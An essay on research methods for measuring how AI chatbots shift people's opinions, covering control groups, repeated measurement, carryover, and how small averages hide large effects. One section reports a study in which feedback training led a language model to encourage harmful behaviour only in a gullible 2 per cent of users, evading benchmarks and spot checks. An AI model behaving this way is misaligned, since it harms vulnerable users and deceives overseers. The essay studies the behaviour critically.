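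In 21.0 per cent of cases, the person crossed the midpoint to the AI's side. In 28.7 per cent, they became more confident in a view the AI shared, and in 9.0 per cent, less confident in a view it opposed. They did not change their answer in 22.1 per cent, and they moved away from the AI's position in the remaining 19.3 per cent.

The answers that moved against the AI give a clue to how many of the others it caused. Wu and colleagues found that many of the people who gave them had misread which side the AI was on, and that movement against the AI was more common when it sounded unsure. But when they reclassified the answers by the side people thought the AI had taken, 12.2 per cent still moved against it. Some of these people may have distrusted the AI. Others would probably have changed their answers anyway, and similar changes in the AI's direction will have counted as agreement with it,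 so the 21.0 per cent isn't the share of answers that the AI flipped.

The study's averages are more reliable, at least for opinions. On opinion questions, the AI supported the person's initial view half the time and opposed it half the time. Changes unrelated to the AI were therefore as likely to go against its side as towards it, and should cancel out in the mean. This makes the mean shift of 10.9 points towards the AI good evidence of influence, even without a group that saw no AI. The comparison between tones is also sound, because each person saw all of them. Responses in a neutral tone shifted people by 15.6 points, and hesitant ones by 10.6.

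The results for factual claims are harder to interpret, because the AI was always right about them. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent, but some of this rise may come from mistakes that people would have corrected on a second look without advice.

People who thought the AI disagreed with them moved about 25 points further towards it than people who thought it agreed. Some of that gap would appear even if the AI had no influence. In the population from the worked example, people who start at 80 drift 6 points towards an AI that opposes them and 6 points away from one that supports them, a gap of 12 points. The drift was presumably smaller in the study, because participants could see their first answer.

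The problem is more serious in Walter's second experiment, which compared three ways of moving Americans towards the middle on immigration: a chatbot, a human persuader offered a $1 bonus for success, and a written list of the same arguments. Participants gave their view on a seven-point scale before and after, and the main outcome was their distance from the midpoint. According to the abstract, all three methods reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points. The reduction was statistically significant for the text (p < 0.001) and the chatbot (p = 0.016), but not for the human persuaders (p = 0.143). After treatment, the three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

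The three methods may have worked about equally well, or people may have drifted towards the middle for reasons unrelated to any of them. The results could look much the same in either case, and the experiment had no untreated group to distinguish the two.

We should expect some drift because Walter excluded everyone who started at the midpoint. Suppose 20 of every 100 people start there. When asked again, 8 of those 20 move one step away from the midpoint, and 8 of the other 80 move one step towards it. Polarisation hasn't changed, but a researcher who had excluded the 20 would see only the 8 people moving in, and the average distance from the midpoint would fall by 0.1 points.

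The people doing the persuading moved by about that much. Their average distance fell from 1.87 to 1.75, although nobody had been told to persuade them. Walter takes this as a sign that trying to persuade someone moderates one's own view. That may be right, since the persuaders had read arguments for both sides and talked to an opponent. But we would also expect people with off-centre views to give answers closer to the centre, on average, the second time they were asked the same question.

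In an earlier experiment, on support for Ukraine, Walter did include a comparison group, and explained that a before-and-after comparison would not be enough because people forget their first answer or don't pay attention. Distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points more among people who talked to the persuading chatbot than among people who discussed Ukraine with a comparison chatbot. This is much better evidence that a chatbot can moderate opinions. The comparison chatbot wasn't quite neutral, though, because it was instructed to leave people more confident in the view they already held. Part of the 0.39 could come from that chatbot keeping people's views from changing.

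*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) uses both kinds of comparison. Its main results, from 19,145 people, compare participants who talked to a chatbot with randomly assigned participants who mostly watched an unrelated video, so they don't depend on before-and-after change.

They then looked for the strategies that made some conversations more persuasive than others. A language model scored 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies, and the researchers related the scores to each participant's before-and-after change. An appendix heading calls that change "an individual level treatment effect", which is wrong for the reasons above. The label is particularly awkward here because the chatbots argued against each participant's initial view, so regression to the mean would also move people towards the chatbot's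 side.

This could affect Chen and colleagues' findings about the chatbot's strategies. Each extra point of "argumentative framing", meaning that the chatbot rebutted and challenged the participant, was associated with 0.33 points less movement towards the chatbot's side on a five-point scale. Someone who only mildly disagrees might tick "strongly disagree" in haste, concede a good deal in conversation so that the chatbot has little to rebut, and tick "disagree" afterwards. The data would then show a gentle conversation followed by a change of mind, though the person's view never moved. Chen and colleagues call their results associations, and note that a chatbot's strategy may depend on how receptive the person already was.

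The guidelines for AI trials list regression to the mean as a threat, giving the example of researchers who recruit low-performing employees and credit AI with an improvement that would partly have happened anyway. Under the guidelines, researchers should assign people at random and specify what the control group does. For Walter's immigration experiment, that could have meant adding a fourth group who gave their opinion, spent a few minutes on something unrelated, and then gave their opinion again.

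## Designs that combine a control group with repeated measurement

A researcher can keep the control group and also measure everyone's opinion twice. In the experiment with 2,000 people, everyone would rate the road charge before the computer assigns them to a group and again at the end. The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used this pre-post design with a control group.

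The control group's second answers show how much ratings change without advice. If people who start at 80 fall by 10 points on average after an adviser argues against the charge, and controls who start at 80 fall by 6, the adviser's average effect on people who start at 80 is −4 points.

### What the first answer adds

A randomised comparison is right on average even without first answers, but first answers make it more precise. If chance puts a few more committed opponents of the charge into the control group, its mean drops and the adviser looks more effective than it is. First answers reveal this imbalance, because people who oppose the charge at the start mostly still oppose it at the end.

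To correct for it, the researcher predicts everyone's second answer from their first, and compares how far the two groups end up from their predictions. In the population from the last section, where answers have a standard deviation of 25 and correlate at 0.8, the prediction for someone who first says 80 is 74. Second answers vary around such predictions with a standard deviation of only 15. If r is the correlation between first and second answers, then roughly:

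standard error with first answers = standard error without them × √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.8 the multiplier is 0.6, so the standard error falls from 1.1 points to 0.67. An estimated effect of 2 points then has an interval of 0.7 to 3.3 instead of −0.2 to 4.2. Without first answers, the researcher would need about 5,600 people to get the same precision.

Researchers sometimes subtract the first answer from the second instead. This is also right on average with a randomised control group, but it amounts to predicting that someone who said 80 will say 80 again. The table gives the standard error for 2,000 people under each method.

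| Correlation between answers | Ignore first answers | Subtract them | Predict from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The choice of correction hardly matters when opinions are stable, but when they are unstable, subtracting people's first answers from their later ones is worse than ignoring the first answers.

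Diaz and Rossiter (2026), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, point out that these gains assume the extra question causes no participants to drop out. By the formula above, the gain and loss in precision cancel out when the share of participants lost equals r². That share is 64 per cent at a correlation of 0.8, more than any sensible survey would lose by adding one question, but only 9 per cent at a correlation of 0.3.

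The result is still an average, however precise it is. The prediction of 74 is the mean second answer for everyone who first says 80, and individual answers typically fall above or below it. If someone in the adviser group goes from 80 to 71, the adviser may have lowered their answer by 3 points. But if they would have said 60 without the adviser, the adviser raised their answer by 11. Worlds A, B and C from the earlier table would all still give an estimate near 2.

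### Does stating a view first make people harder to move?

Asking people what they think before they receive advice can make them want to look consistent or please the researcher. It may also start them thinking about considerations that the adviser would otherwise have raised first. These reactions could make the adviser's effect larger or smaller than it would have been without the initial question. A control group doesn't remove this problem, because the researcher asks both groups beforehand.

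Political scientists long avoided asking twice for this reason. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested the worry in six studies by comparing designs with and without repeated measurement. The designs tended to give the same results, and those with repeated measurement were much more precise. They recommended repeated measurement "whenever possible", and by January 2025 at least 88 studies had cited the paper to justify using it.

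In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a much larger test and found a small but consistent distortion. They gave six short experiments to 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person did two of the experiments, chosen at random, without repeated measurement and the other four with it. In three of the experiments, repeated measurement meant giving an opinion before as well as after reading a message. In the other three, it meant rating two versions of a policy instead of one.

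Repeated measurement made the estimated effect smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons (six experiments in three panels). On average it reduced the effect by 20 per cent, with an interval of 11.5 to 28.5 per cent. In one panel, for example, telling people that foreign aid is about 1 per cent of the US federal budget raised support for aid by 11.1 points on a 0-100 scale among people who had not given an opinion beforehand, and by 6.8 points among people who had. Both exceptions came from a question about how close a methadone clinic should be to people's homes, where seeing both versions increased the effect by 77 per cent in one panel and 8 per cent in another.

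I don't think the two studies contradict each other much. Even with thousands of people in each panel, only 5 of the 16 reductions were individually statistically significant. Clifford and colleagues had about a tenth as much data in total, so they could easily have missed a reduction of this size.

Spacing the two questions further apart didn't help. Each extra survey item between them was associated with an effect smaller by about 1.4 per cent of the average, although people with longer gaps had also taken part in more of the other experiments in between.

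Pressure to be consistent is a plausible cause, but many people don't seem to know whether they have been consistent. In the experiments with a message, 30 per cent of answers changed between the two questions. In half of those cases the person reported that their view had stayed about the same, and in another 11 per cent they reported a change in the opposite direction to the real one. The reduction was 54 per cent among people who correctly described whether and how they had changed, and only 2 per cent among the rest. This fits the idea that people hold back when they remember their first answer. Jordan and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive, because the message itself affected who described their change correctly, so the two groups are no longer properly randomised.

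Whether a researcher should accept the distortion depends on the size of the effect and of the study. In the experiment with 2,000 people, a 20 per cent reduction turns a true effect of 2 points into 1.6. That error of 0.4 is small next to the fall in the standard error from 1.12 to 0.67, so asking first usually gives an estimate closer to the truth. If the true effect is 10 points, asking first causes an error of 2 points, which outweighs the gain in precision. The break-even point is an effect of about 4.5 points. With 20,000 people it drops to about 1.4, because the standard errors are already smaller and asking first reduces them by less.

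In the draft, Jordan and colleagues recommended repeated measurement for "most" research applications. They still recommend it in the later version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, but for "many" applications.

The 20 per cent figure may not carry over to AI advisers, because a one-line message about foreign aid is very different from a ten-minute conversation, which gives people reasons they can cite for changing their minds. If it did carry over, the 8.8-point effect of GPT-4o in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* would have been about 11 points among people who had not rated the stance first. Those people are more relevant for most purposes, since hardly anyone rates a policy stance before asking a chatbot about it.

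### The Solomon four-group design

In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to measure the effect of asking people for their opinion before treatment. The researcher separately randomises who gives this initial opinion and who gets the treatment. Here are invented mean final answers for the four resulting groups.

| | Adviser | Control | Adviser's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked beforehand | 57 | 49 | 8 |
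| Not asked beforehand | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Comparing the two control groups shows that being asked lowered support by 1 point. Comparing the two effects shows that being asked also reduced the adviser's influence by 2 points. A researcher with only the top row would have found an effect of 8 points and could not have known that it was 10 points for people who had not been asked.

Jordan and colleagues used this design in their three message experiments, randomly assigning both who gave an earlier opinion and who read which message.

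The drawback is that a difference between two effects is hard to estimate. With 500 people in each of the four groups, and first answers used wherever they exist, the standard error of the 2-point reduction is about 1.8 points. The confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 5.6, so the researcher couldn't tell whether asking for a first answer made people harder to move, easier to move or neither. The study would need about 13,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of this size.

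### Answering both with and without the adviser

In a crossover, everyone answers the same question twice, once with the adviser and once alone, in random order. The design is appealing because each person contributes to both sides of the comparison. If the standard deviation and correlation are the same as before and the first round does not affect the second, a crossover with 200 people has a standard error of 1.1 points, matching that of the two-group experiment with 2,000.

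The problem is carryover, the effect of the first round on the second answer. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) works out how carryover affects the estimate. In the paper's model, a person's answer is the sum of a baseline, the adviser's effect if the person has the adviser in that round, and, in the second round only, carryover from the first. The adviser's effect and the carryover can both vary from person to person.

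Suppose the baseline is 50 and the adviser's true effect is 10 points. Suppose also that people who consult the adviser first keep 8 of those points when they later answer alone, and that answering alone first has no lasting effect.

| Order | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, then alone | 60 | 58 |
| Alone, then adviser | 50 | 60 |

In the first round, the people with the adviser are 10 points above the people without it, which is the true effect. In the second round, the gap is only 2 points (60 against 58), because the people now answering alone still hold most of the view they reached with the adviser. The average of the two rounds, called the pooled estimate, is 6 points.

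Liu and Zhang define the carryover gap as the average carryover from the control condition minus the average carryover from the treatment. In this example it is 0 − 8 = −8. Their general result is:

first-round difference = average effect

second-round difference = average effect + carryover gap

pooled estimate = average effect + ½ × carryover gap

So the pooled estimate is 10 − 4 = 6, and recruiting more people makes it more precise without removing the error. The error can be larger if the two orders have different numbers of people and the researcher averages each person's assisted answer minus their unassisted answer. That difference is 2 points for people who had the adviser first and 10 for the others, so with twice as many people in the adviser-first order, the average is 4.7. Liu and Zhang recommend a regression that estimates each round's difference separately, which gives the two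 rounds equal weight however many people follow each order.

Carryover does not bias the pooled estimate if it is the same on average in both orders. If answering any question about the charge raised the next answer by 3 points, those 3 points would cancel. For an AI adviser, though, equal carryover would mean that thinking alone shifts people's later answers as much as the advice does, and in the same direction, which is hard to believe if the adviser has any real influence. If thinking alone raised the next answer by 3 points and the advice raised it by 8, the pooled estimate would be 7.5.

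The pooled estimate can still be a reasonable guide to an effect's direction. Liu and Zhang calculate how large a carryover gap would have to be to make a significant result insignificant. The smallest such gap, as a multiple of the pooled estimate, is 2 × (1 − 1.96/t), where t is the size of the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. For t = 6 this is 1.35, so a pooled estimate of 6 points would remain significant with any gap below about 8 points in the same direction as the estimate. In the eight papers they examined, the threshold averaged 1.17 and the estimated gap averaged 0.35, ignoring its sign. In our example the gap is in the opposite direction, which makes the pooled estimate too small, so the researcher would correctly conclude that the adviser raised support but would underestimate the increase.

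### Why a test for carryover doesn't make pooling safe

As a precaution, the researcher can first check for carryover by comparing the second-round difference with the first-round difference, then pool the rounds if the two don't differ significantly.

In the crossover with 200 people, the carryover gap is −8 points, but the standard error of the test is 6.7, so the test misses the gap nearly four times out of five. The researcher then pools the rounds and typically reports an effect of about 6, with an interval of 3.8 to 8.2, which excludes the true value of 10. The first round alone would have given a wider interval, about 3 to 17, that includes the true value.

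The test for carryover is so weak because it compares one group's total over both rounds with the other group's total, and stable differences between people add up in those totals. The pooled estimate compares each person with themselves, which cancels those differences. Liu and Zhang show that, under conditions they consider typical of social science, the test has less power to detect a carryover gap than the first round has to detect the treatment effect. A study large enough for the test to be reliable is therefore large enough to estimate the treatment effect from the first round alone.

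Data from Clifford and colleagues, in which 453 people rated spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" in random order, illustrate the danger of the test-then-pool procedure. If there were a carryover gap of 0.19 on the three-point scale, the procedure's 95 per cent confidence interval would contain the true effect only 43 per cent of the time.

Even with no carryover gap, the figure would be 92.4 per cent. The shortfall arises because the test reuses the first-round data. If the first-round difference happens to be unusually high, it will also tend to differ from the second-round difference, and the test may then reject pooling. The researcher therefore relies on the first round alone just when chance has pushed its result furthest from the truth.

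Liu and Zhang think researchers should keep using crossovers. The first round is a valid randomised experiment whatever happens later, and a second round is often easy to add. They recommend arguing from knowledge of the subject that the carryover gap is small, and reporting how large it could be without changing the conclusion. When the treatment is advice and the question stays the same, it is difficult to argue that the gap is small, so the first-round estimate is usually the one to report.

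### Why advice can't be washed out

Medical researchers deal with carryover by leaving a gap between treatments, called a washout period. A painkiller leaves the bloodstream within a day or so and the pain returns, so the patient is in the same condition as before the treatment. Crossovers don't work for every drug, since a patient cured of an infection doesn't get it back when the drug wears off.

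Advice is more like the cure. If an adviser tells someone that a similar charge cut traffic by a fifth in another city, they may remember the figure for years, or forget it but remember deciding to support the charge. Waiting weakens the influence without removing it. If our adviser's effect faded at the rate given earlier for GPT-4o, about 4 of the 10 points would remain after a month, and the pooled estimate would be 8 instead of 10.

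The researcher could instead have everyone answer alone first. No one would then carry advice into their unassisted answer, but the study would have no control group, leaving only the before-and-after comparison from the last section.

### Many questions for one person

The crossover fails because the person has already had advice on the question they must now answer alone. The researcher can avoid this by never asking the same question twice. Suppose a woman answers 40 questions about local policy, and a computer randomly picks 20 for her to discuss with the adviser. She answers the other 20 alone. The difference between her mean assisted answer and her mean unassisted answer estimates the adviser's average effect on her across the 40 questions.

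Tucker-Drob (2011), in *Individual Differences Methods for Randomized Experiments*, observed that researchers had mainly used randomised experiments to study average effects, and described designs for studying how effects differ between people. One way to study these differences is to randomly assign each person's questions to different conditions, as Conlon and Schwardmann did when they randomised AI chats across tasks.

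The answers need a common scale because an adviser might favour the road charge and oppose a new car park, so its influence would raise one rating and lower the other. The researcher can score every answer by how much it supports the adviser's side, provided that they decide in advance which side that is for all 40 questions, including those the participant will answer without the adviser.

The logic is the same as in the two-group experiment, with questions in place of people. If she answers n questions in each condition, then:

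standard error = s × √(2/n)

Here s is the residual standard deviation, which measures how much her answers vary after the researcher has allowed for what can be predicted about each question, for instance from other people's answers. The standard error is 0.82 times s with 3 questions per condition and 0.1 times s with 200. The table shows what this means in points if s is 15.

| Questions per condition | Standard error as a multiple of s | Standard error in points |
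|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 1.5 |

With 3 questions per condition, even an average effect of 20 points on this woman would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 200 per condition, an effect of 3 points would be just about detectable. But at five minutes per conversation, she would spend nearly 17 hours talking to the adviser. Asking that many questions is feasible for quick judgements, such as whether a headline is true, but much less so for questions that people need to talk through.

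The design also assumes that advice on one question doesn't affect her answers to the others. An adviser that persuades her to support the road charge because it would reduce congestion may also make her more favourable to higher parking fees, which she rates without advice. Suppose the adviser's true average effect on her is 10 points, but spillover raises her unassisted answers by 4 points and adds nothing to her assisted ones, where the adviser has already made the same case. The measured effect would then be 6 points. This is the carryover problem again, and a control group would cause the same bias if its members had picked up some of the advice.

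The researcher can reduce spillover by choosing largely unrelated questions, such as parking fees, school uniforms and the best treatment for a bad knee. But an average over such a mixture is harder to interpret and may be a poor measure of the participant's susceptibility on any one subject. The researcher can also partly check for spillover by randomising the order of the questions. If the participant's unassisted answers move towards the adviser's side as she receives more advice, spillover is a likely explanation, though so is a change in her views for some other reason.

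Even without spillover, the result is an average over questions. An average effect of 2 points on this woman could mean that the adviser moved her by 2 points on every question, or by 40 points on one question in twenty and not at all on the rest. The adviser's effect on her view of the road charge remains unobserved, because she answered that question only once.

### Separating real differences from noise

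If many people each answer many questions, the researcher can estimate how much the adviser's average effect varies between them. The measured effects will vary more than the true ones. With 20 questions per condition and s at 15, each person's measured effect has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the measured effects would differ even if the adviser influenced everyone equally.

Because the researcher knows roughly how large this noise is, they can subtract it:

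variance of true effects = variance of measured effects − (standard error)²

If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 7 points, the variance of the true effects is 49 − 22.5 = 26.5, so their standard deviation is about 5 points. An ordinary crossover doesn't allow this calculation, even without carryover, because it gives only one difference per person and so can't show how much that difference would vary if the person repeated the experiment.

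Researchers usually fit a mixed model, which estimates the mean effect and the variation between people together. The psychologist Niall Bolger and colleagues argued for this approach in 2019, using data from four repeated-measures experiments. They said experimenters should start by assuming that effects differ between people, instead of treating the differences as error around a single effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Bolger says that researchers have to discuss the whole distribution of effects.

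## How a small average can hide large effects on some people

When an adviser affects people differently, its average effect is a weighted sum. Divide a population into subgroups so that each person belongs to exactly one. Write p for a subgroup's share of the population and e for the mean effect within it. Then, for k subgroups:

average effect = p₁ × e₁ + p₂ × e₂ + … + pₖ × eₖ

Suppose an adviser raises support for the road charge by 40 points among 2 per cent of the people who consult it, and has no effect on the other 98 per cent. The average effect is 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0, or 0.8 points. This is dilution, in which averaging over many unaffected people hides a large effect on a few.

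Now suppose the adviser raises support by 20 points among 52 per cent of people and lowers it by 20 points among the other 48 per cent. Everyone has moved by 20 points, but because of cancellation the average change is again only 0.8 points (0.52 × 20 − 0.48 × 20). Worlds B and C in the earlier table were small examples of the two patterns.

An experiment with 2,000 people has a standard error of 1.1 points, so it would usually fail to distinguish an effect of 0.8 points from zero. A researcher would need about 31,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect, or 11,000 if everyone also rated the charge beforehand. Even if the effect were detected, most readers would take 0.8 points on a 100-point scale to mean that the adviser hardly matters.

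Dilution can hide large effects on only a limited share of people. If the adviser moves nobody in the opposite direction, an average of 0.8 points means that at most 8 per cent of people can have moved by 10 points or more, because 8 per cent of people moving 10 points each is enough to produce that average. Cancellation has no such limit, because large movements in one direction can offset large movements in the other.

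### An experiment in which opposite effects cancelled

Conlon and Schwardmann showed cancellation with a real chatbot in a March 2026 experiment. Each of 1,510 American adults made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. For example, they chose how much of $3 to give to a stranger, divided money between a savings account and a stock fund, or predicted what a company would earn. Before each decision, they indicated which way they were leaning. In the giving task, they could lean towards sending little or nothing, or towards sending a substantial amount.

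A computer then assigned each decision to one of three conditions. In the first, people went straight to their final choice. In the second, they discussed the decision for two and a half to four minutes with a baseline chatbot instructed to imitate products like ChatGPT. In the third, the chatbot also had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning. Everyone made three decisions in each condition and a tenth decision in a condition picked at random. People stated a leaning in all three conditions, so any drift towards the middle that would have happened anyway cancels out of the comparison.

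The baseline chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter people and agree with them. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, yet it pushed people away from the direction they already favoured. The table shows the effects in standard deviations of the control group's choices, where "up" means towards the higher answer in each task. The last column applies the formula above to equal numbers of people leaning each way.

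| Comparison with no chat | People leaning up | People leaning down | Average with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline chatbot | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.005 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.012 | +0.021 | about +0.005 |

The baseline chatbot lowered the choices of people who were leaning up and raised the choices of people who were leaning down. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about one standard deviation apart, and the chat closed roughly a fifth of that gap. But a researcher who hadn't asked about leanings would have seen only the average effect of −0.005, with a standard error of about 0.017 and a confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. That interval would look like precise evidence that the chatbot did nothing, even though it excludes the true effect on either group.

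The effects cancel this completely only because the groups are the same size, which was roughly true in most of the tasks. If 70 per cent of people had been leaning up, the average would have been −0.05.

(Nobody would have much use for an average over all 30 tasks anyway, because "up" means generosity in one task and optimism about a company in another. But the narrowing wasn't confined to a few tasks. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30, though the reduction was at least marginally significant in only 10.)

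These hidden effects were not large. Each would be a little under 3 points on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25. Each is also an average, so the −0.113 may combine many people whose answers didn't change with a few whose answers changed a lot.

They also weren't obviously harmful. People moved towards the middle, and on tasks with a correct answer their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the baseline chat than without one. On the other tasks, nobody can check whether the movement was an improvement. People became more certain of their choices on both kinds of task, but that is weak evidence of better judgement. The more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty more than the baseline one did but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

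The baseline chatbot must have brought people together partly through what it said, and not only by giving them more time to think than the control group, which had no conversation. The more sycophantic chatbot gave people just as much opportunity to think but had almost no average effect on either group. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the baseline chatbot raised considerations people had neglected, and that these outweighed its tendency to agree. In the more sycophantic version, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the two effects roughly cancelled out on average. That could mean that hardly anyone moved, or that some people became more extreme while others with the same leaning became more moderate.

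Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart. Only six correctly predicted both that it would bring the groups together and that more sycophancy would work against this.

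### A model trained to exploit 2 per cent of its users

While cancellation requires two sizeable groups that move in opposite directions, dilution requires only a small group that is unusually easy to influence and an adviser that treats this group differently or affects it more. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how ordinary training could produce such an adviser.

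The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played users who described a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rated the first model's replies. The researchers then trained the first model to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down, and repeated the cycle several times.

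In one version, 98 per cent of the simulated users approved of sound advice. The other 2 per cent had descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. After training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and gave the rest appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't explicitly say that someone was gullible but differed between the two groups in other ways.

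A model has an incentive to distinguish the 2 per cent of users who approve of being encouraged from the 98 per cent who don't, because it can then get approval from both groups. If it encouraged everyone or no one, it would lose the approval of one group.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the change. The model trained with 2 per cent exploitable users scored the same on them as it had before training. Reading a sample of its conversations might not have revealed the change either. Even if the model had encouraged every exploitable user, a random sample of 100 conversations would have contained about two such cases, with a 13 per cent chance of containing none.

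Williams and colleagues measured only the model's replies and involved no real users, so their experiment can't show that an adviser changed anyone's view. They chose the figure of 2 per cent themselves, so it isn't an estimate of how many people are easy to exploit. They argue that the result matters as long as some small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That seems right as a warning about training on user ratings, but a real person might give a reply a thumbs-up and then ignore it.

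### Rare cases in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in actual use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used language models to rate each conversation for several kinds of what they call disempowerment. These include reality distortion, where a person comes to hold false beliefs, and action distortion, where a person acts against their own values. In tests, over 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale.

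They distinguish between conversations that could have had such an effect and conversations in which the person showed signs that it had happened:

| What the raters looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion, such as the AI confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
| Signs that reality distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory | 0.048% |
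| Signs that action distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the AI had drafted | 0.018% |

The overall rates are low partly because about 40 per cent of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8 per cent.

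These percentages are shares of conversations, and the share of people affected could be quite different. Suppose someone has 200 conversations a year, each with an independent 0.048 per cent chance of showing signs of reality distortion. That person would have about a 9 per cent chance of at least one such conversation. If the same few people account for most of the cases, the share of users affected would be far smaller. The cases are probably somewhat concentrated, since signs of distortion were more common when a user was in distress or emotionally attached to the AI.

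More importantly, the study has no control group. Suppose a man already suspects that his neighbours are spying on him. He describes some odd noises to a chatbot, it tells him he is right, and he confronts the neighbours that evening. Without the chatbot, he might have confronted them anyway or let the matter drop, and the transcript would be the same either way. This uncertainty affects many of the conversations, because people in the reality-distortion cases most commonly sought confirmation of a belief and built on it when they got it.

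Sharma and colleagues describe their figures as a likely lower bound, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never return to say so. But some of the people they counted would have reached the same belief or taken the same action without the AI. So 0.048 per cent could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often the AI caused the harm. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials as a next step.

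A trial of the usual size would not help much. If 1,000 people each had one conversation with the adviser, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none of them showed signs of reality distortion. If the adviser moved 0.05 per cent of people by 40 points, its average effect would be 0.02 points, and a trial would need nearly 50 million people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

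An AI company could do better by randomly giving users one of two versions of its model and counting the severe cases under each. With 1.5 million conversations divided equally between the versions, the company could probably detect a rise from 0.048 to 0.06 per cent, if we treat the conversations as independent. This would measure one version's influence relative to the other, not relative to having no AI.

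The Claude data lend some support to one assumption in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, because some real users do seem to reward disempowering behaviour. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts they had designed to elicit disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. This is some evidence that a standard training method doesn't push models strongly towards such replies, although the test didn't involve training a model directly on users' ratings.

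### Evidence that persuasion moves different groups alike

There is substantial evidence that small averages do not usually hide large effects. In political persuasion, researchers have looked hard for groups that respond very differently to the same message and have mostly not found them.

Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) draws on a series of randomised experiments to argue that almost everyone moves a little in the direction of new information, including people who dislike it. Backlash, meaning movement away from what the information supports, is "rare to nonexistent". In the book's 2021 draft, the typical effect of an article or video is about 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect on each group in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is about the same size.

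In one of Coppock's examples, Americans read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. Among participants recruited online, the article raised support for the tax by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and by 0.54 among Democrats. In a second sample, of people who work in or around policymaking, the effects were 0.52 among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats.

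"In parallel" describes the online result only loosely, since Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. Coppock acknowledges that the effects are not exactly equal across groups, and that a large enough experiment will detect the differences. Coppock's more important claim is that groups don't move in opposite directions. If that is right, the effects on different groups can't be cancelling out much in the average.

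Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, looked for exceptions on a larger scale, testing 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. They compared effects by who had paid for the advertisement, who saw it and what it said, to test the common explanation that average effects are small because persuasion works well only in particular circumstances. They concluded that the effects were small throughout.

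Guess and Coppock (2018) tried to create conditions that favoured backlash in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. In one of three experiments, they surveyed 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw invented research showing that gun control reduces deaths and injuries, some saw research pointing the other way, and a control group saw neither. Guess and Coppock found no backlash among supporters or opponents of gun control, or in their experiments on two other issues.

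If a subgroup's average effect runs against the evidence, at least some of its members must have moved against the evidence. But an average in the expected direction doesn't show that everyone moved in that direction, as world C illustrated.

Guess and Coppock also compared the spread of people's answers in each condition, because effects that vary from person to person can increase it. The spread didn't appear to differ between conditions in the gun-control experiment. This is some evidence against large effects in opposite directions, but almost none against a large effect on a few people that is diluted in the average. If an adviser moves a random 2 per cent of people by 40 points, the standard deviation of everyone's answers rises only from 25 to about 25.6. Chance alone produces differences of that size with 700 people in a group, which is roughly the number in that experiment.

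Comparing parties does not help to detect dilution either. Suppose that 2 per cent of Republicans and 2 per cent of Democrats are easy to exploit, and an adviser moves all of them by 40 points and no one else. Each party's average rises by 0.8 points, so persuasion looks parallel. The comparison would reveal the exploitable people only if they were much more common in one party than in the other.

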